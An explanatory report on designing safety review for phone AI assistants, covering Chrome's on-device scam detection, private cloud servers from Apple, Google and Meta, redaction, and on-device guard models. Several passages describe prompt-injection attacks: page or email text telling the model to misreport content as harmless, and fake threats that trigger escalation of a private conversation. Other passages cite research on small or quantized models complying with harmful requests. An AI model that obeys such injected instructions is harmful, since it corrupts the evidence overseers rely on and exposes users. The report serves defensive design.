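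Chrome sends these summaries only for people who have turned on Enhanced Protection, its strongest security mode, and it doesn't run the check in incognito windows. Everyone else benefits indirectly when Google adds newly discovered sites to its blocklists. Similarly, if the reviewer found the bleach mistake in the conversations of people who had opted in, the phone assistant's developer could send every phone a rule that warns about that mixture.

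### Why Google runs the model on the device

Bawa and colleagues say that the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes. A crawler, a program that visits pages to inspect them, will often arrive after the site has gone, but the user's browser loads it during the attack.

Scammers can also show crawlers a different page from the one victims see. text/plain's *Cloaking, Detonation, and Client-side Phishing Detection* (2024) explains that scammers look for signs of a security company's computers, such as a range of internet addresses, and "play innocent" when they find them. This trick fails on the victim's device, because the scammer has to show the victim the real page to steal anything.

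The argument about short-lived sites applies well to chat. A local model can word its mistakes differently each time, so a list of known bad answers would miss many of them, and the device is the only place where a new answer exists. The argument about hidden pages applies only when the user is the potential victim. A user who wants instructions for making a poison has a reason to deceive the reviewer and controls the device that reports to it.

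Relying on users to opt in has a similar limit. People who fear scams have a good reason to turn on Enhanced Protection, but few would opt in to a check designed to stop them from getting what they want.

### Prompt injection and timing

Bawa and colleagues acknowledge potential weaknesses in the system, including *prompt injection* and "timing bypass", and say that Google is exploring solutions. In prompt injection, a page contains text meant to control the model, such as an instruction to describe the page as a recipe blog. If this works, the scammer writes part of the evidence that the server relies on. A phone assistant would have the same problem with documents, because an email that the user asks it to summarise could contain a false claim and an instruction to report the exchange as harmless.

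Google doesn't define "timing bypass", but it presumably includes pages that appear harmless until the check is over. Chromium's code doesn't repeat the keyboard-lock check while the user stays at the same address, which saves work but might let such a page avoid detection. A chat app would need to check each new answer, because a harmless conversation can later turn to a riskier subject, such as a medicine dose.

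Chrome runs the model asynchronously to avoid interrupting the user's browsing, and limits the model's use of the graphics chip. Google doesn't say how long the warning takes to appear. A warning after ten seconds would often be early enough for a tech support scam, since the victim usually has to phone someone and follow instructions first.

### Results and changes since the launch

Google introduced the feature in stages, according to its *Chrome 137 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2025). Chrome 134 collected summaries of pages that locked the keyboard, and Chrome 135 began to show warnings based on them. Google then did the same for pages selected by a reputation score on its server, collecting summaries in Chrome 137 and showing warnings in Chrome 138.

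This would be a sensible way to introduce a reviewer for chat. The provider could run it silently for one version and have people examine a sample of its objections before letting it interrupt users. In the earlier example, where only 8% of the reviewer's objections were right, the provider would discover the problem during the silent trial, before users lost any good answers.

At launch, Google hoped to cover fake package-tracking messages and scams about unpaid road tolls next. In *Go behind the browser with Chrome's new AI features*, it later promised protection against fake viruses and fake giveaways. One set of Google release notes listed on-device scam detection for Android as upcoming, and a later set included it in its release summary.

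Google may also be moving some of the work back to the server. Chromium's code includes a setting that lets Android phones use a server-side model "instead of the on-device model". Another setting sends queries to a server-side Gemini model and can log a page's content if the page's scam score is high enough. The code doesn't show whether Google has turned on either setting for users. If it did, the server would presumably receive the page's text rather than just a summary.

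Little public evidence shows how well the summaries work. *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams* (Bawa and Parakh, 2025) says that Enhanced Protection keeps people "twice as safe" from phishing and other scams as the standard mode, but this describes the whole mode, which existed before Nano. Neither of Google's launch posts says how many scams Nano helped to catch or how many legitimate pages Chrome wrongly covered with a warning. The feature shows that a company can run this arrangement in a major browser, but not how much accuracy the server loses by reading a summary.

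### Sending less from a chat

A phone assistant could use the same method by starting with a small report and uploading the full exchange only if the server asks for it. How small the report can be depends on what the reviewer has to recognise:

| What the phone sends | Bleach example | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Category and risk score | "household cleaning, low risk" | decide whether to ask for more |
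| One-sentence summary | "suggests a way to clean a bathroom" | very little, because the mixture is missing |
| Redacted extract | "Yes, you can mix bleach and vinegar" | recognise the mistake and correct it |
| Full exchange | the question, answer and earlier messages | check whether the context changes the verdict |

Chrome's one-sentence summary works for scams because a scam page's purpose is usually what makes it dangerous. Even a good summary of this kind would miss the danger in the bleach answer, because the answer's purpose is innocent and the danger lies in one detail.

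Asking for the full exchange also takes time. In the earlier example, the local model finished writing after 10 seconds and the verdict took effect at 11.5 seconds. If the phone first writes a 20-word report at the same speed, the report is ready at 11.3 seconds. The server's request for more arrives at 12.8 seconds and the verdict at 14.3, when a steady reader has read 57 words instead of 46. The extra 2.8 seconds matters little for most advice, provided the user has already agreed to such uploads. Asking for permission each time would take much longer.

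Triggers reduce the number of uploads further. Suppose 5,000 of the earlier 100,000 exchanges set off a trigger, including 80 of the 100 harmful ones, and the phone uploads those 5,000 in full. If the reviewer still flags 90% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones, it catches 72 harmful exchanges instead of 90 and raises 49 false alarms instead of 999. About 60% of its flags are then correct.

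The false-alarm figure is probably too optimistic, because harmless exchanges that set off a trigger are likely to look suspicious to the reviewer too. If all 999 of the original false alarms also set off a trigger, only 7% of the reviewer's objections would be right. Users would still upload 95% fewer exchanges, but the reviewer would catch 18 fewer harmful ones.

A good trigger for chat would be something the phone can detect without understanding the answer, such as a chemical name, a dose, a link or a phone number. Chromium also has a trigger for pages that copy text to the clipboard. In a chat app, a tap on the copy button would be a useful signal because it suggests the user is about to use the answer.

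### Removing personal details before the upload

An extract can still reveal who the user is, so the phone would have to redact it before sending it. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several systems in which a small model removes personal information before the text goes to a larger one, including one system tested on real clinical letters.

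*LLM-Redactor* (2026) describes a simple version. A detector on the device finds names, email addresses and similar details, and replaces each one with a label. The same address always gets the same label, so the text still shows who did what. The device keeps the real values in memory and puts them back into the server's reply. A reviewer's correction could refer to "person 1", and the phone would show the user the real name.

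The privacy of this method depends on how many details the detector finds. If it finds 95% of email addresses, the other 5% leak. A conversation with ten addresses would then have about a 40% chance of leaking at least one, assuming the misses are independent.

Language models can recognise less regular details, but their results vary widely. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing* (2026) reports tests in which a model with 30 billion parameters let through 117 of 215 secrets (54.4%), while one with 70 billion let through 3 of 250 (1.2%). A model with only 7 billion removed every personal secret, such as National Insurance numbers and medical data. It also removed institutional secrets from concise, expert prompts, but leaked many from the prompts of "lazy" users.

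The 7-billion-parameter model's result is encouraging for phones, where most secrets are personal. But a model more than four times as large did far worse, so a provider can't judge a redactor by its size. The provider would need to test the exact model on messages like those its users write, and many of those users will be closer to "lazy" than "expert".

Removing every name may not be enough to hide a person's identity. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) gives the example of a 67-year-old who had a heart stent fitted at a particular hospital three months ago, takes aspirin daily and wants advice on exercise. Together, these details identify the person, but a server that received none of them could not give useful advice.

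A reviewer may be able to work from a vaguer description. It needs the stent, the aspirin and the three months to judge whether the exercise is safe, but it doesn't need the hospital, and "in their sixties" is probably as good as the exact age. A vaguer description would make the person harder to identify, but the local model has to pick out which details matter medically, and a weak model may remove the wrong ones.

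The subject of a request is harder to hide. *Ask Without Telling* (2026) points out that a request can reveal its purpose even after the device has removed the sensitive values. In the paper's solution, the local model rewrites the task as a different one, gets a general method from the cloud, and applies it to the original task. This could work for planning how to share supplies among hospitals, because the same method would work for other goods. It would not work for a safety review, because a server can't tell whether bleach and vinegar are dangerous together if the phone has replaced them with something else.

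Redaction also affects quality. *P2Skill* (2026) tested a method in which a small local model removes private details using instructions refined by a cloud model. The method sent fewer labelled identifiers than every existing method that uploads text, and it preserved answer quality more often than the method closest to it on privacy. But answering on the device preserved quality even more often. The tests didn't select questions too hard for the local model, where the cloud should help most, and they counted only identifiers labelled in advance.

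Asynchronous review avoids part of this problem because the user already has the local model's answer, which was based on the full question. Redaction can make only the review worse. It is unclear how much worse, because these studies mostly measured answer quality, not the accuracy of safety verdicts. The most relevant result is probably the drop in accuracy that Zhou and colleagues saw when they withheld the retrieved evidence from their release check. They removed far more than names, so careful redaction should do less damage.

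### When the local model doesn't notice the danger

If a local model tells a user that bleach and vinegar are safe to mix, it will probably also give that answer a low risk score and summarise it as cleaning advice. Neither the score nor the summary would prompt the server to request the full exchange. Because the same model produces the answer and the summary, the same factual error can make the answer wrong and keep the server from detecting it.

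In the example with triggers, the reviewer caught 72 of the 100 harmful exchanges. If the phone sent summaries instead of the exchanges, and half of the summaries left out the danger, the reviewer would catch about 36. The reports would also mislead the provider, because a local model that was worse at recognizing danger would report fewer problems.

Chrome has some protection against this. A scam page has to lock the keyboard to use that trick, however Nano assesses the page, and the server can choose pages to examine by their reputation. The server can also compare the summary with the page's address and other data. A reviewer of chats would have much less information to compare with a summary, because a newly written answer has no address or reputation. The reviewer could still request full exchanges on subjects where the same version of the local model has made mistakes before.

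The phone could also prompt the local model for facts instead of a judgement. Chrome's early instructions requested a brand and an intent, rather than a verdict on whether the page was a scam. A chat app could request the substances, amounts and actions that the answer recommends. The model can report that it recommended mixing bleach with vinegar even if it can't identify the chlorine gas risk, and the server can then recognise the danger.

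An even safer option is for ordinary code to copy out every sentence that contains a trigger word, so the model can't leave any out. This would catch "mix bleach and vinegar" but miss "add the stuff you use to whiten laundry". It would also upload more of the user's text, including many harmless sentences about bleach.

When Chrome has no summary to send, Chromium's code gives a reason, such as that the model was unavailable or that the page had no text, which might happen with a scam page made entirely of pictures. A chat server could ask for the full exchange when a summary is missing, although someone with a modified app could avoid this by sending a false summary.

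Random checks would help the provider find what the summaries leave out. Chromium sends reports on a random sample of pages from trusted sites. The rate in the code is one in a million, although the comment beside it gives one in 100,000. A chat provider would need a much higher rate. Suppose people who had agreed to random uploads produced 10 million exchanges, with the same share of harmful ones as before, and their phones uploaded a random 1% in full. Those 100,000 uploads would include about 64 harmful exchanges that the summaries and triggers had not revealed or the reviewer had missed.

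That should be enough to show which subjects the local model describes badly. For subjects such as medicine doses, where one missed detail can cause serious harm, it would probably be better to skip the summary and upload the full exchange from users who have agreed to it.

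## Cloud servers designed so that their operator cannot read the data

A summary can leave out the detail that makes an answer dangerous, so the reviewer sometimes needs the full exchange. Apple, Google and Meta have each built cloud servers that are meant to process people's data without letting the company's staff read it. A reviewer on such a server could correct the bleach advice and then delete the conversation. It couldn't alert a person to a threat without weakening the promise of privacy that makes these servers attractive.

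The three companies built these servers to answer requests that are too demanding for the phone. None of them describes using the servers to review answers a phone's model has already given, so what follows about review is an inference from the designs.

### How Apple's servers handle a request

Apple's Private Cloud Compute system runs the larger models behind some Apple Intelligence features. A messaging service can use end-to-end encryption because its servers only pass messages on, but a server running a language model must decrypt the text to process it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company tries to keep the decrypted text inside the machine processing it.

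The phone checks the server's software before sending it any data. Apple lists a fingerprint of every software release in a public log, and it can't remove an entry without outsiders noticing. Each server sends the phone a signed statement, called an *attestation*, of the software it is running. If the statement doesn't match a release in the log, the phone doesn't send the data.

The phone then encrypts the request so that only the checked servers can decrypt it. The machines that distribute requests among the servers see only limited metadata, such as which model a request needs. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential proves that the request is legitimate without showing who sent it.

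The server deletes the request and the response after answering, so it keeps nothing from one request to the next. This is called *stateless processing*. Apple also left out the tools administrators normally use to look inside a server, including remote login and general-purpose logs. The only monitoring data that can leave the server are audited measurements that Apple has specified in advance.

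Outsiders can inspect the software. Apple promises to publish every production release within 90 days of adding it to the log. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools that let researchers run and modify the software on a Mac. If Apple added a function that copied conversations to its staff, it would have to list the altered software in the log before any phone would use it, and researchers could find the function once Apple published the release.

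This would protect against the kind of quiet rule change that makes server-side review risky in DeepSeek's case. But a reviewer with a new censorship rule could run for up to 90 days before outsiders could examine its software.

### How Google's and Meta's systems differ

Google uses its system for suggestions on Pixel phones and summaries of recordings, according to its *Private AI Compute*. It hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the system, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days doing so. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded that the system protects users well against rogue employees, but that Google as an organisation could still extract their data.

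The phone relies on Google to check the attestation. It encrypts data with a key built into its software, and a central Google system decides which servers may use the matching private key. Google could therefore authorise a modified server that sent copies of the data elsewhere. At the time of the audit, Google published only fingerprints of the programs and said that outsiders would be able to inspect more later.

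Anderson and colleagues consider some power to access data unavoidable, because whoever designs the hardware could add a hidden way to extract it. The same applies to Apple's own chips, so "cannot read" means that Apple could read the data only through a deliberate and probably risky effort.

Meta built its system so that WhatsApp could summarise unread messages and suggest replies without Meta reading the messages. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) says that the phone itself checks the attestation. A separate company, Cloudflare, keeps the log of approved software. Researchers can examine the programs, but Meta keeps its models and system prompts (a model's standing instructions) private.

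That secrecy would matter a great deal for a reviewer, because its rules could be contained entirely in its model and prompt. Suppose the provider changed the prompt so that the reviewer looked for criticism of a government instead of dangerous chemistry. Outsiders could see from the log that the prompt had changed, but they couldn't read the new one.

| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
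| Main uses described | demanding Apple Intelligence requests | Pixel suggestions and recording summaries | WhatsApp summaries and writing help |
| Who checks the server's attestation | the phone | Google's central system | the phone |
| What outsiders can inspect | every production release | fingerprints of programs, as of late 2025 | programs, but not models or system prompts |

Google and Meta already run safety checks inside these servers. Google's "AI Safety Modules" check the cloud model's response against company policies and look for copyrighted material. Meta says some of its models may classify their inputs, and its log has entries for the thresholds used in "integrity checks".

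Meta also hides how much data passes to and from the classifiers, so that its staff can't work out what a classifier decided. The classifiers are good evidence that a reviewer can work inside such a server, although they check exchanges with a cloud model rather than an on-device one. Hiding the amount of data also suggests that Meta treats the verdict as private, which rules out an ordinary flag to the provider.

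### What changed in 2026

Apple's Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple chips in Apple data centres. On 8 June 2026, the company announced that it would also use Google's data centres, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the servers there use Nvidia graphics chips, Intel processors and a Google security chip, and handle the most demanding tasks.

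Apple still controls the software, and its devices accept only software it has approved. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so one dishonest supplier shouldn't be able to fake it alone. Some protections weren't ready at the announcement, and Apple planned to add them during a summer preview.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described a flaw in the program that sets up an Apple server at startup. An attacker who supplied the server's configuration could write files with full administrator rights and redirect some of the server's operating data to another machine. Apple paid the researcher $150,000.

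He used Apple's research tools to find the flaw, which is a good argument for letting outsiders inspect the software. But because the flaw was in Apple's genuine program, a phone that compared the program with the public log would probably have found nothing wrong. Attestation shows which software a server runs, not whether that software is secure.

Trail of Bits' audit of Meta's system, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity. NCC Group found another 21, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. CyberInsider reported that Meta resolved most of Trail of Bits' findings before launch.

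One serious finding was that the phone had no guarantee that an attestation was fresh, so an attacker might have been able to reuse an old one. In the design Meta now describes, the phone sends a new random number with each connection, and the server must include it in the signed attestation.

Apple also pays for regular independent audits of how it sets up and protects its servers. The latest covers the year to 30 April 2026. Apple notes that the auditor gives no assurance about its AI services. A similar audit of a reviewer could show that the provider handled exchanges securely, but users would need separate evidence that the reviewer's verdicts were right.

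### Correcting the answer and erasing the exchange

This design works well for retractions and warnings. For example, after the local model recommends mixing bleach and vinegar, the phone checks a server, encrypts the exchange and uploads it. The reviewer writes a correction, the server returns it and deletes everything, and the app replaces the bad answer. The user gets the same protection an ordinary server would provide, but the provider never learns what they asked.

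The companies' rules about what they may use data for could also allow this kind of review. Apple promises to use the data only for what the user requested, which could include a correction, as in the argument over European law. Meta says it can't cause any data to be shared unless the user acts. An app that followed Meta's rule would need the user to turn the review on, or to understand that sending a message also sends it for review.

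Because the server does not store exchanges, the phone has to upload the earlier conversation again whenever the reviewer needs context. Meta's system already works this way for chats. In a conversation of ten equally long exchanges, the server would process one exchange for the first review, two for the second and so on, for a total of 55 instead of 10. Sending only the previous exchange as context would reduce the total to 19, but the reviewer might miss a danger that builds up slowly.

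The provider also can't count one person's violations. Apple's credentials don't identify the user, and Google's system starts a new session for each prompt so that Google can't link the prompts to each other. Microsoft can suspend a Paint user after repeated abuse, but a provider using these servers would have to keep the count on the phone, where a user might be able to reset it by reinstalling the app.

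### When someone else is in danger

Suppose a man tells his phone assistant that he is going to shoot his former manager on Friday, and asks for help with a farewell letter to his sister. The local model writes the letter. The reviewer detects the threat, and within two seconds the app removes the letter and shows a crisis line number. The server then deletes the exchange.

The system has worked as designed, but nobody has warned the manager. The provider can't look up the conversation and doesn't know whose phone sent it. If the man ignores the crisis line, the review will have achieved very little.

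When the reviewer returned an "escalate" verdict, the app could report the threat by sending the exchange and the man's account details from the phone to the provider's safety team. The server would still keep nothing, so the provider could truthfully describe it as stateless. But it would be misleading to tell users that nobody else can read their conversations, because the safety team would receive some of them.

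Most of those conversations would probably be harmless. Suppose ten of 10 million exchanges contain a real threat, and the reviewer catches nine of them and wrongly escalates one in 10,000 of the others. The safety team would receive about 1,009 exchanges, fewer than 1% of them real threats, even with a hundred times fewer false alarms than in the earlier example. The rest might come from novelists, people quoting films and people who were briefly angry.

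A more private option is to lock the flagged exchange so that the provider and an independent body must both agree to open it, then delete it after a few days. But neither can judge the threat without reading the exchange. The lock protects almost nobody if they open every flagged exchange, and they may open one too late if they wait for another reason, such as a call from a relative.

Escalation could also create a new way to attack users. Meta argues in its white paper that prompt injection can't expose a user's messages to outsiders, because features on its servers don't share data with anyone else. A reviewer that could alert people would remove that protection. An attacker could email the user a fake threat, and when the user asked the assistant to summarise it, the reviewer might forward the whole conversation to the safety team.

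A provider could reasonably decide to escalate or not. If it never escalates, some people may come to harm that a phone call could have prevented, but if it does, many innocent users will lose the privacy they were promised. It should at least tell users before they start which verdicts lead to a report, and publish the part of the app that handles reporting so that researchers can check.

### Appeals and finding the reviewer's mistakes

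Appeals are easier because the user wants someone to read the exchange. WhatsApp already lets users export a report containing what they sent to Meta's servers, the response they received, and the attestation details. The reports are off by default, and the phone creates them only when the user asks.

A review app could use the same idea when the reviewer wrongly withdraws a good answer. The user could send the exchange and the verdict to the provider, and the server would still erase its own copy. This would work only if the phone kept a hidden copy of the withdrawn answer.

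Appeals give the provider a poor sample of the reviewer's mistakes, though. People will complain about good answers that disappeared but, as with Phi Silica, they won't report harmful ones that they believed. To find those, the provider needs to study ordinary exchanges. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) similarly notes that training a model on users' data would require the company to retain it. Volunteers could let the provider keep some of their exchanges on a separate server, without a guarantee of deletion.

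The provider can also learn something from totals, without seeing any text. Meta lets numerical counters leave its servers after a review, so a provider could count the objections to each version of the local model. In the earlier example, the reviewer objected to 1,089 of 100,000 exchanges. If an update doubled the number of harmful answers from 100 to 200, objections would rise only 8%, to about 1,178.

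A rise of that size could plausibly be chance, although it would stand out among millions of exchanges. Separate counters for subjects such as household chemicals would help more, because a new fault would have a larger effect on one of them. The provider would then know where to look and could invent questions about cleaning to test the local model. This seems the best way to find faults without reading anyone's conversations.

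| What the provider wants to do | What has to leave the server | Effect on the promise to erase |
|---|---|---|
| Retract or warn | a verdict, sent only to the phone | none |
| Notice a faulty update | totals for each version and subject | small, if the totals cover many people |
| Hear an appeal | nothing, because the phone has a copy | none, since the user chooses to disclose it |
| Study missed harms | real exchanges | the promise fails for those exchanges |
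| Warn someone in danger | the exchange and the user's identity, directly or through the phone | the conversation is no longer private |

### What can still leak

Encryption hides the words in a message but not necessarily its length. Anderson and colleagues found that Google's system didn't pad messages to hide their length. If a review system had the same weakness, an observer could tell a short "pass" from a long correction without decrypting either. The server could prevent this by padding every verdict to 1,000 characters, and 100,000 verdicts would still total only about 100 megabytes.

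Timing is harder to hide. Anderson and colleagues also found that, under certain conditions, someone might identify users of Google's relay from the timing of their traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google considers the risk low because so many people use the system at once. If a reviewer checked every answer, the pattern of uploads would match the user's conversations. Random delays would blur the pattern but lengthen the exposure window.

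Some information may leave the servers by design. For certain WhatsApp features, Meta may see the user's IP address, although it can't read the request. When a model on Meta's servers needs current information, it sends a search query outside those servers in plain text. Meta allows up to five queries per prompt, each limited to 100 characters, and doesn't attach the user's identity.

If a reviewer searches the web to check a medical claim, its queries leave the protected server. Five queries could contain up to 500 characters, more than half the length of a 900-character answer, and even a 27-character query such as "bleach vinegar chlorine gas" reveals the subject. A medical reference library stored on the server would avoid this, though the provider would have to keep it up to date.

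An attacker with physical access to the servers is another risk. Meta acknowledges that the memory on its graphics chips isn't encrypted, and that data passing between these chips may not be either. To protect that data, it relies partly on the speed of the connections and the lack of commercial equipment for intercepting them. Apple photographs the components of its servers at high resolution during manufacture and fits the servers with a switch that detects tampering. Physical attacks are unlikely to affect someone asking about cleaning products, but are a greater concern for a dissident hiding from a government.

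### Delay, cost and encrypted computation

Apple, Google and Meta don't seem to have published measurements of how much these protections add to response times or costs. The relay and the attestation check must add some delay, and Meta gives up a common way to save computation by not storing a model's intermediate results between requests.

Asynchronous review can tolerate some extra delay. If the protections added one second to the earlier example, the verdict on the whole answer would take effect at 12.5 seconds instead of 11.5, and a steady reader would have read 50 words by then instead of 46. The phone could check the server while the local model was still writing, which would remove part of the delay. The extra second would matter more in blocking review, because the user would have nothing to read while waiting.

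An approach that takes less computation is to send the server numbers calculated from the text instead of the text itself. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits a model between a device and a server this way. The server still sees the decrypted numbers, and the paper states that the design doesn't replace secure hardware or encrypted computation. Its speed tests compare ways of splitting a model, so they don't show how long a private review would take.

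*Fully homomorphic encryption* would offer a much stronger guarantee. The server would run the guard model on encrypted text and return an encrypted verdict that only the phone could open, so users would never have to trust the provider with readable text. Anderson and colleagues say that the best known methods are "many orders of magnitude" too slow for AI models. Splitting the computation among several independent companies, so that no single one sees the text, is also impractical for now.

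They don't give a figure for guard models, which can be much smaller than the models that write answers. But if encryption made a 0.3-second check even 10,000 times slower, the verdict would arrive after 50 minutes, far too late for the bleach advice. That might be soon enough for a flag, but the provider couldn't read the flag either.

A very small classifier might run fast enough under encryption, but it could probably also run on the phone, so the text wouldn't have to leave the device. Encrypting the computation would then make sense mainly if the provider wanted to keep the classifier secret, for example so that people couldn't study it to find ways around it.

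## Checking on the device instead

A classifier small enough to run on the phone can check an answer before the user sees it, without uploading anything, which makes it the strongest alternative to asynchronous review. A local checker is weaker than one on a server, but the published tests suggest it catches nearly as many openly harmful exchanges. Its bigger drawbacks are false alarms, factual mistakes it can't recognise and, on some phones, slowness.

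### How often small models comply with harmful requests

A guard on a phone has many harmful responses to catch, because small models refuse harmful requests less reliably than large ones. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports that, across 15 families of small models, 37.3% of the models tested complied with more than half of the harmful requests, even without any attempt to trick them. Two StableLM models with 1.6 billion parameters complied with 76% and 61% of the requests, roughly four times the rate of the 12-billion-parameter model in the same family.

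Phones may add a second problem, *quantization*, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits (often 4 instead of 16) so that it fits in memory. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) tested 170 harmful requests on seven quantized models running on phones. Three of the models, Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5, gave unsafe answers to more than 80% of direct requests. The paper used an automatic test for refusals to identify safe answers, so rambling, useless replies probably counted as unsafe. It also didn't test the unquantized models, which may have given unsafe answers just as often.

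Direct comparisons give mixed results. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-3B complied with harmful requests slightly more often after 4-bit quantization, while a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied less often. The Llama model also refused more harmless requests that were worded like attacks, so it may just have become more cautious. *Silent Alarm* (2026) likewise notes that compression can weaken or strengthen refusals.

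Heavier compression can be much riskier. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) describes experiments on compressing the cache that holds a model's intermediate results from earlier in the conversation. With a 4-bit cache, DeepSeek-7B stopped refusing one of the 17 requests it had refused at 16 bits (5.9%). With a 3-bit cache, it stopped refusing 11 of them (64.7%). The exact rates are uncertain because the sample is so small, but the jump is large. The nine models in the experiments broke down at different settings, and no setting was safe for all of them. A provider therefore has to test the exact version it ships and retest it whenever it changes the compression.

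### Filtering the request

Nakka and colleagues built LiteLMGuard, a guard with only 15 million parameters that classifies whether the local model should answer a user's request. They trained it on examples from a set of 2,440 requests generated with GPT-4o. The set covers 61 kinds of harm, and half of the requests in it are acceptable.

The guard is separate from the local model, so it can also protect people if someone has tampered with that model. Nakka and colleagues worry about attackers who publish models that behave well at full precision but turn harmful once quantized.

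On three phones, the check took about 135 milliseconds on average, and individual requests took between 85 and 480 milliseconds. The app can finish it before the local model starts to answer, and most users wouldn't notice the delay. The server in the earlier example needed 1.5 seconds.

LiteLMGuard recognised about 94% of the harmful requests, some of which were disguised. ShieldGemma, a far larger guard model from Google, scored roughly four percentage points higher. But every request in this test was harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

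A test on their own mixed dataset gives better evidence about false alarms. The guard wrongly blocked either 1.6% or 2.9% of acceptable requests, depending on which class the published error rates refer to. At those rates, the 99,900 harmless exchanges in the earlier example would produce about 1,600 or 2,900 false alarms, compared with 999 for the server's reviewer. The number might be lower in everyday use, because the acceptable requests in the dataset are about sensitive subjects rather than everyday ones like recipes and emails.

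The guard's most serious limitation is that it never receives the answer, so it would miss the local model's own mistakes, such as the bleach advice.

### Checking the answer on the phone

*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a compact guard from Meta that can check the answer along with the request. The researchers removed the least useful parts of a small language model, quantized the rest to 4 bits and trained the result to imitate a guard with 8 billion parameters. A guard only needs to output a few words, so they also cut the number of tokens it can output from 128,000 to 20, including "safe", "unsafe" and the numbers of the harm categories. The guard takes up 440 megabytes.

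Many phones have enough memory for the guard. *Understanding Large Language Models in Your Pockets* (2024) reports that, on six devices, a 7-billion-parameter model used about 3.8 gigabytes of memory and a 1-billion-parameter model used less than 1 gigabyte. The guard would add about 12% to the larger model's memory use, but at least 44% to the smaller one's.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. On a Motorola phone, the guard took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token, which is roughly when the app would learn the verdict. In the earlier example, the local model took 2 seconds to write its first 30 words. If the app held those words until the guard finished, the user might see nothing for 4.5 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds with a server check.

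Newer phones should be faster, and Fedorov and colleagues used only the phone's main processor, without any AI chip. But the guard and the local model would share the same hardware, which could slow both down.

### How many more harmful answers a server would catch

Fedorov and colleagues compared the compact guard with its 8-billion-parameter counterpart on the same internal test. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful examples a guard catches with the share of its objections that are correct:

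| Model | Size | F1, English | Harmless examples flagged, English | Harmless examples flagged, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact guard | 0.4 GB | 0.904 | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 14.9 GB | 0.939 | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4 | not given | 0.805 | 15.2% | 12.3% |

They don't report the share of harmful examples each model caught, but we can estimate it. If the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, F1 = 2*c*/(1 + *c* + *f*), where *c* is the share of harmful examples caught and *f* is the share of harmless ones flagged. This gives a *c* of 89.4% for the compact guard in English and 92.0% for the larger one. If 100 in every 100,000 exchanges were harmful, the larger guard would catch about three more of them than the compact one.

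This estimate depends on the mix of examples. If the test had twice as many harmless examples as harmful ones, the compact guard would have caught slightly more than the larger one (96.3% against 95.6%). Even if nearly all the examples were harmful, the larger guard's lead would be only six per 100,000 exchanges. ShieldGemma's lead over LiteLMGuard suggests a similar figure of about four per 100,000.

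The difference in false alarms is much greater. At these rates, the compact guard would flag about 8,400 of the 99,900 harmless exchanges, and the larger one about 4,000. Neither number would be acceptable if the app withheld every flagged answer. On this evidence, the larger guard's main benefit is that it blocks fewer harmless answers, especially in languages such as German.

A larger model isn't automatically a better reviewer. GPT-4 did worse than both guards in English, but the comparison favored the guards, because Meta had trained them for this task and gave GPT-4 only instructions. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current model might do much better.

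No published test seems to compare a phone guard with a current large model on answers that phone models actually wrote. The server's advantage would probably be larger in such a test, at least for factual mistakes. Recognising the bleach advice as dangerous takes some knowledge of chemistry, which a guard about as small as the local model may lack. Fedorov and colleagues acknowledge that recognising some kinds of harm requires factual, up-to-date knowledge, and recommend more complex systems where those harms matter most. The estimate of three extra catches is therefore reasonable for openly harmful text but could be far too low for bad advice.

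### Looking inside the local model

*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead targets wrong answers directly. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *hidden states*. A *probe* is a simple formula that turns one of these lists into a probability. HARISSA uses one probe before the model starts writing, to predict whether it will answer correctly, and another on the finished answer, to estimate whether it is right.

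Alkiek and colleagues had the model answer questions with known answers, graded its answers, and fine-tuned it so that probes could predict the grades from its hidden states. The probes need no second model and add no measurable delay.

They tested the method with Qwen 3.5 4B, a model small enough for a laptop or phone, on multiple-choice questions in the style of US medical licensing exams:

| Method | Correct answers | Average time |
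|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 78.8% | 9.8 s |
| Reasoning before every answer | 86.2% | 81.0 s |
| HARISSA, reasoning only when the probe doubts the direct answer | 85.7% | 33.0 s |

The times come from calculations for a data-centre graphics card, so a phone would be slower.

HARISSA can also withhold an answer and pass the question to a person. It did this for 8.7% of the medical questions, which removed 32% of the wrong answers. Without this step, it would give about 143 wrong answers in 1,000 questions. With it, HARISSA would withhold 87 answers, about 46 of them wrong, and still give the other 97 wrong answers. About half of its objections would be right, compared with 8% in the earlier example, but mistakes on medical exams are far more common than harmful chats.

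The probe predicts wrong answers better than the model's own token probabilities do. On a set of general reasoning questions, withholding the 10% of answers that the probe rated lowest left 4.9% of the questions with wrong answers, compared with 7.6% when token probabilities were used to choose which answers to withhold. A design like Shin's, which contacts the server when those probabilities are evenly spread, might therefore do better with a probe.

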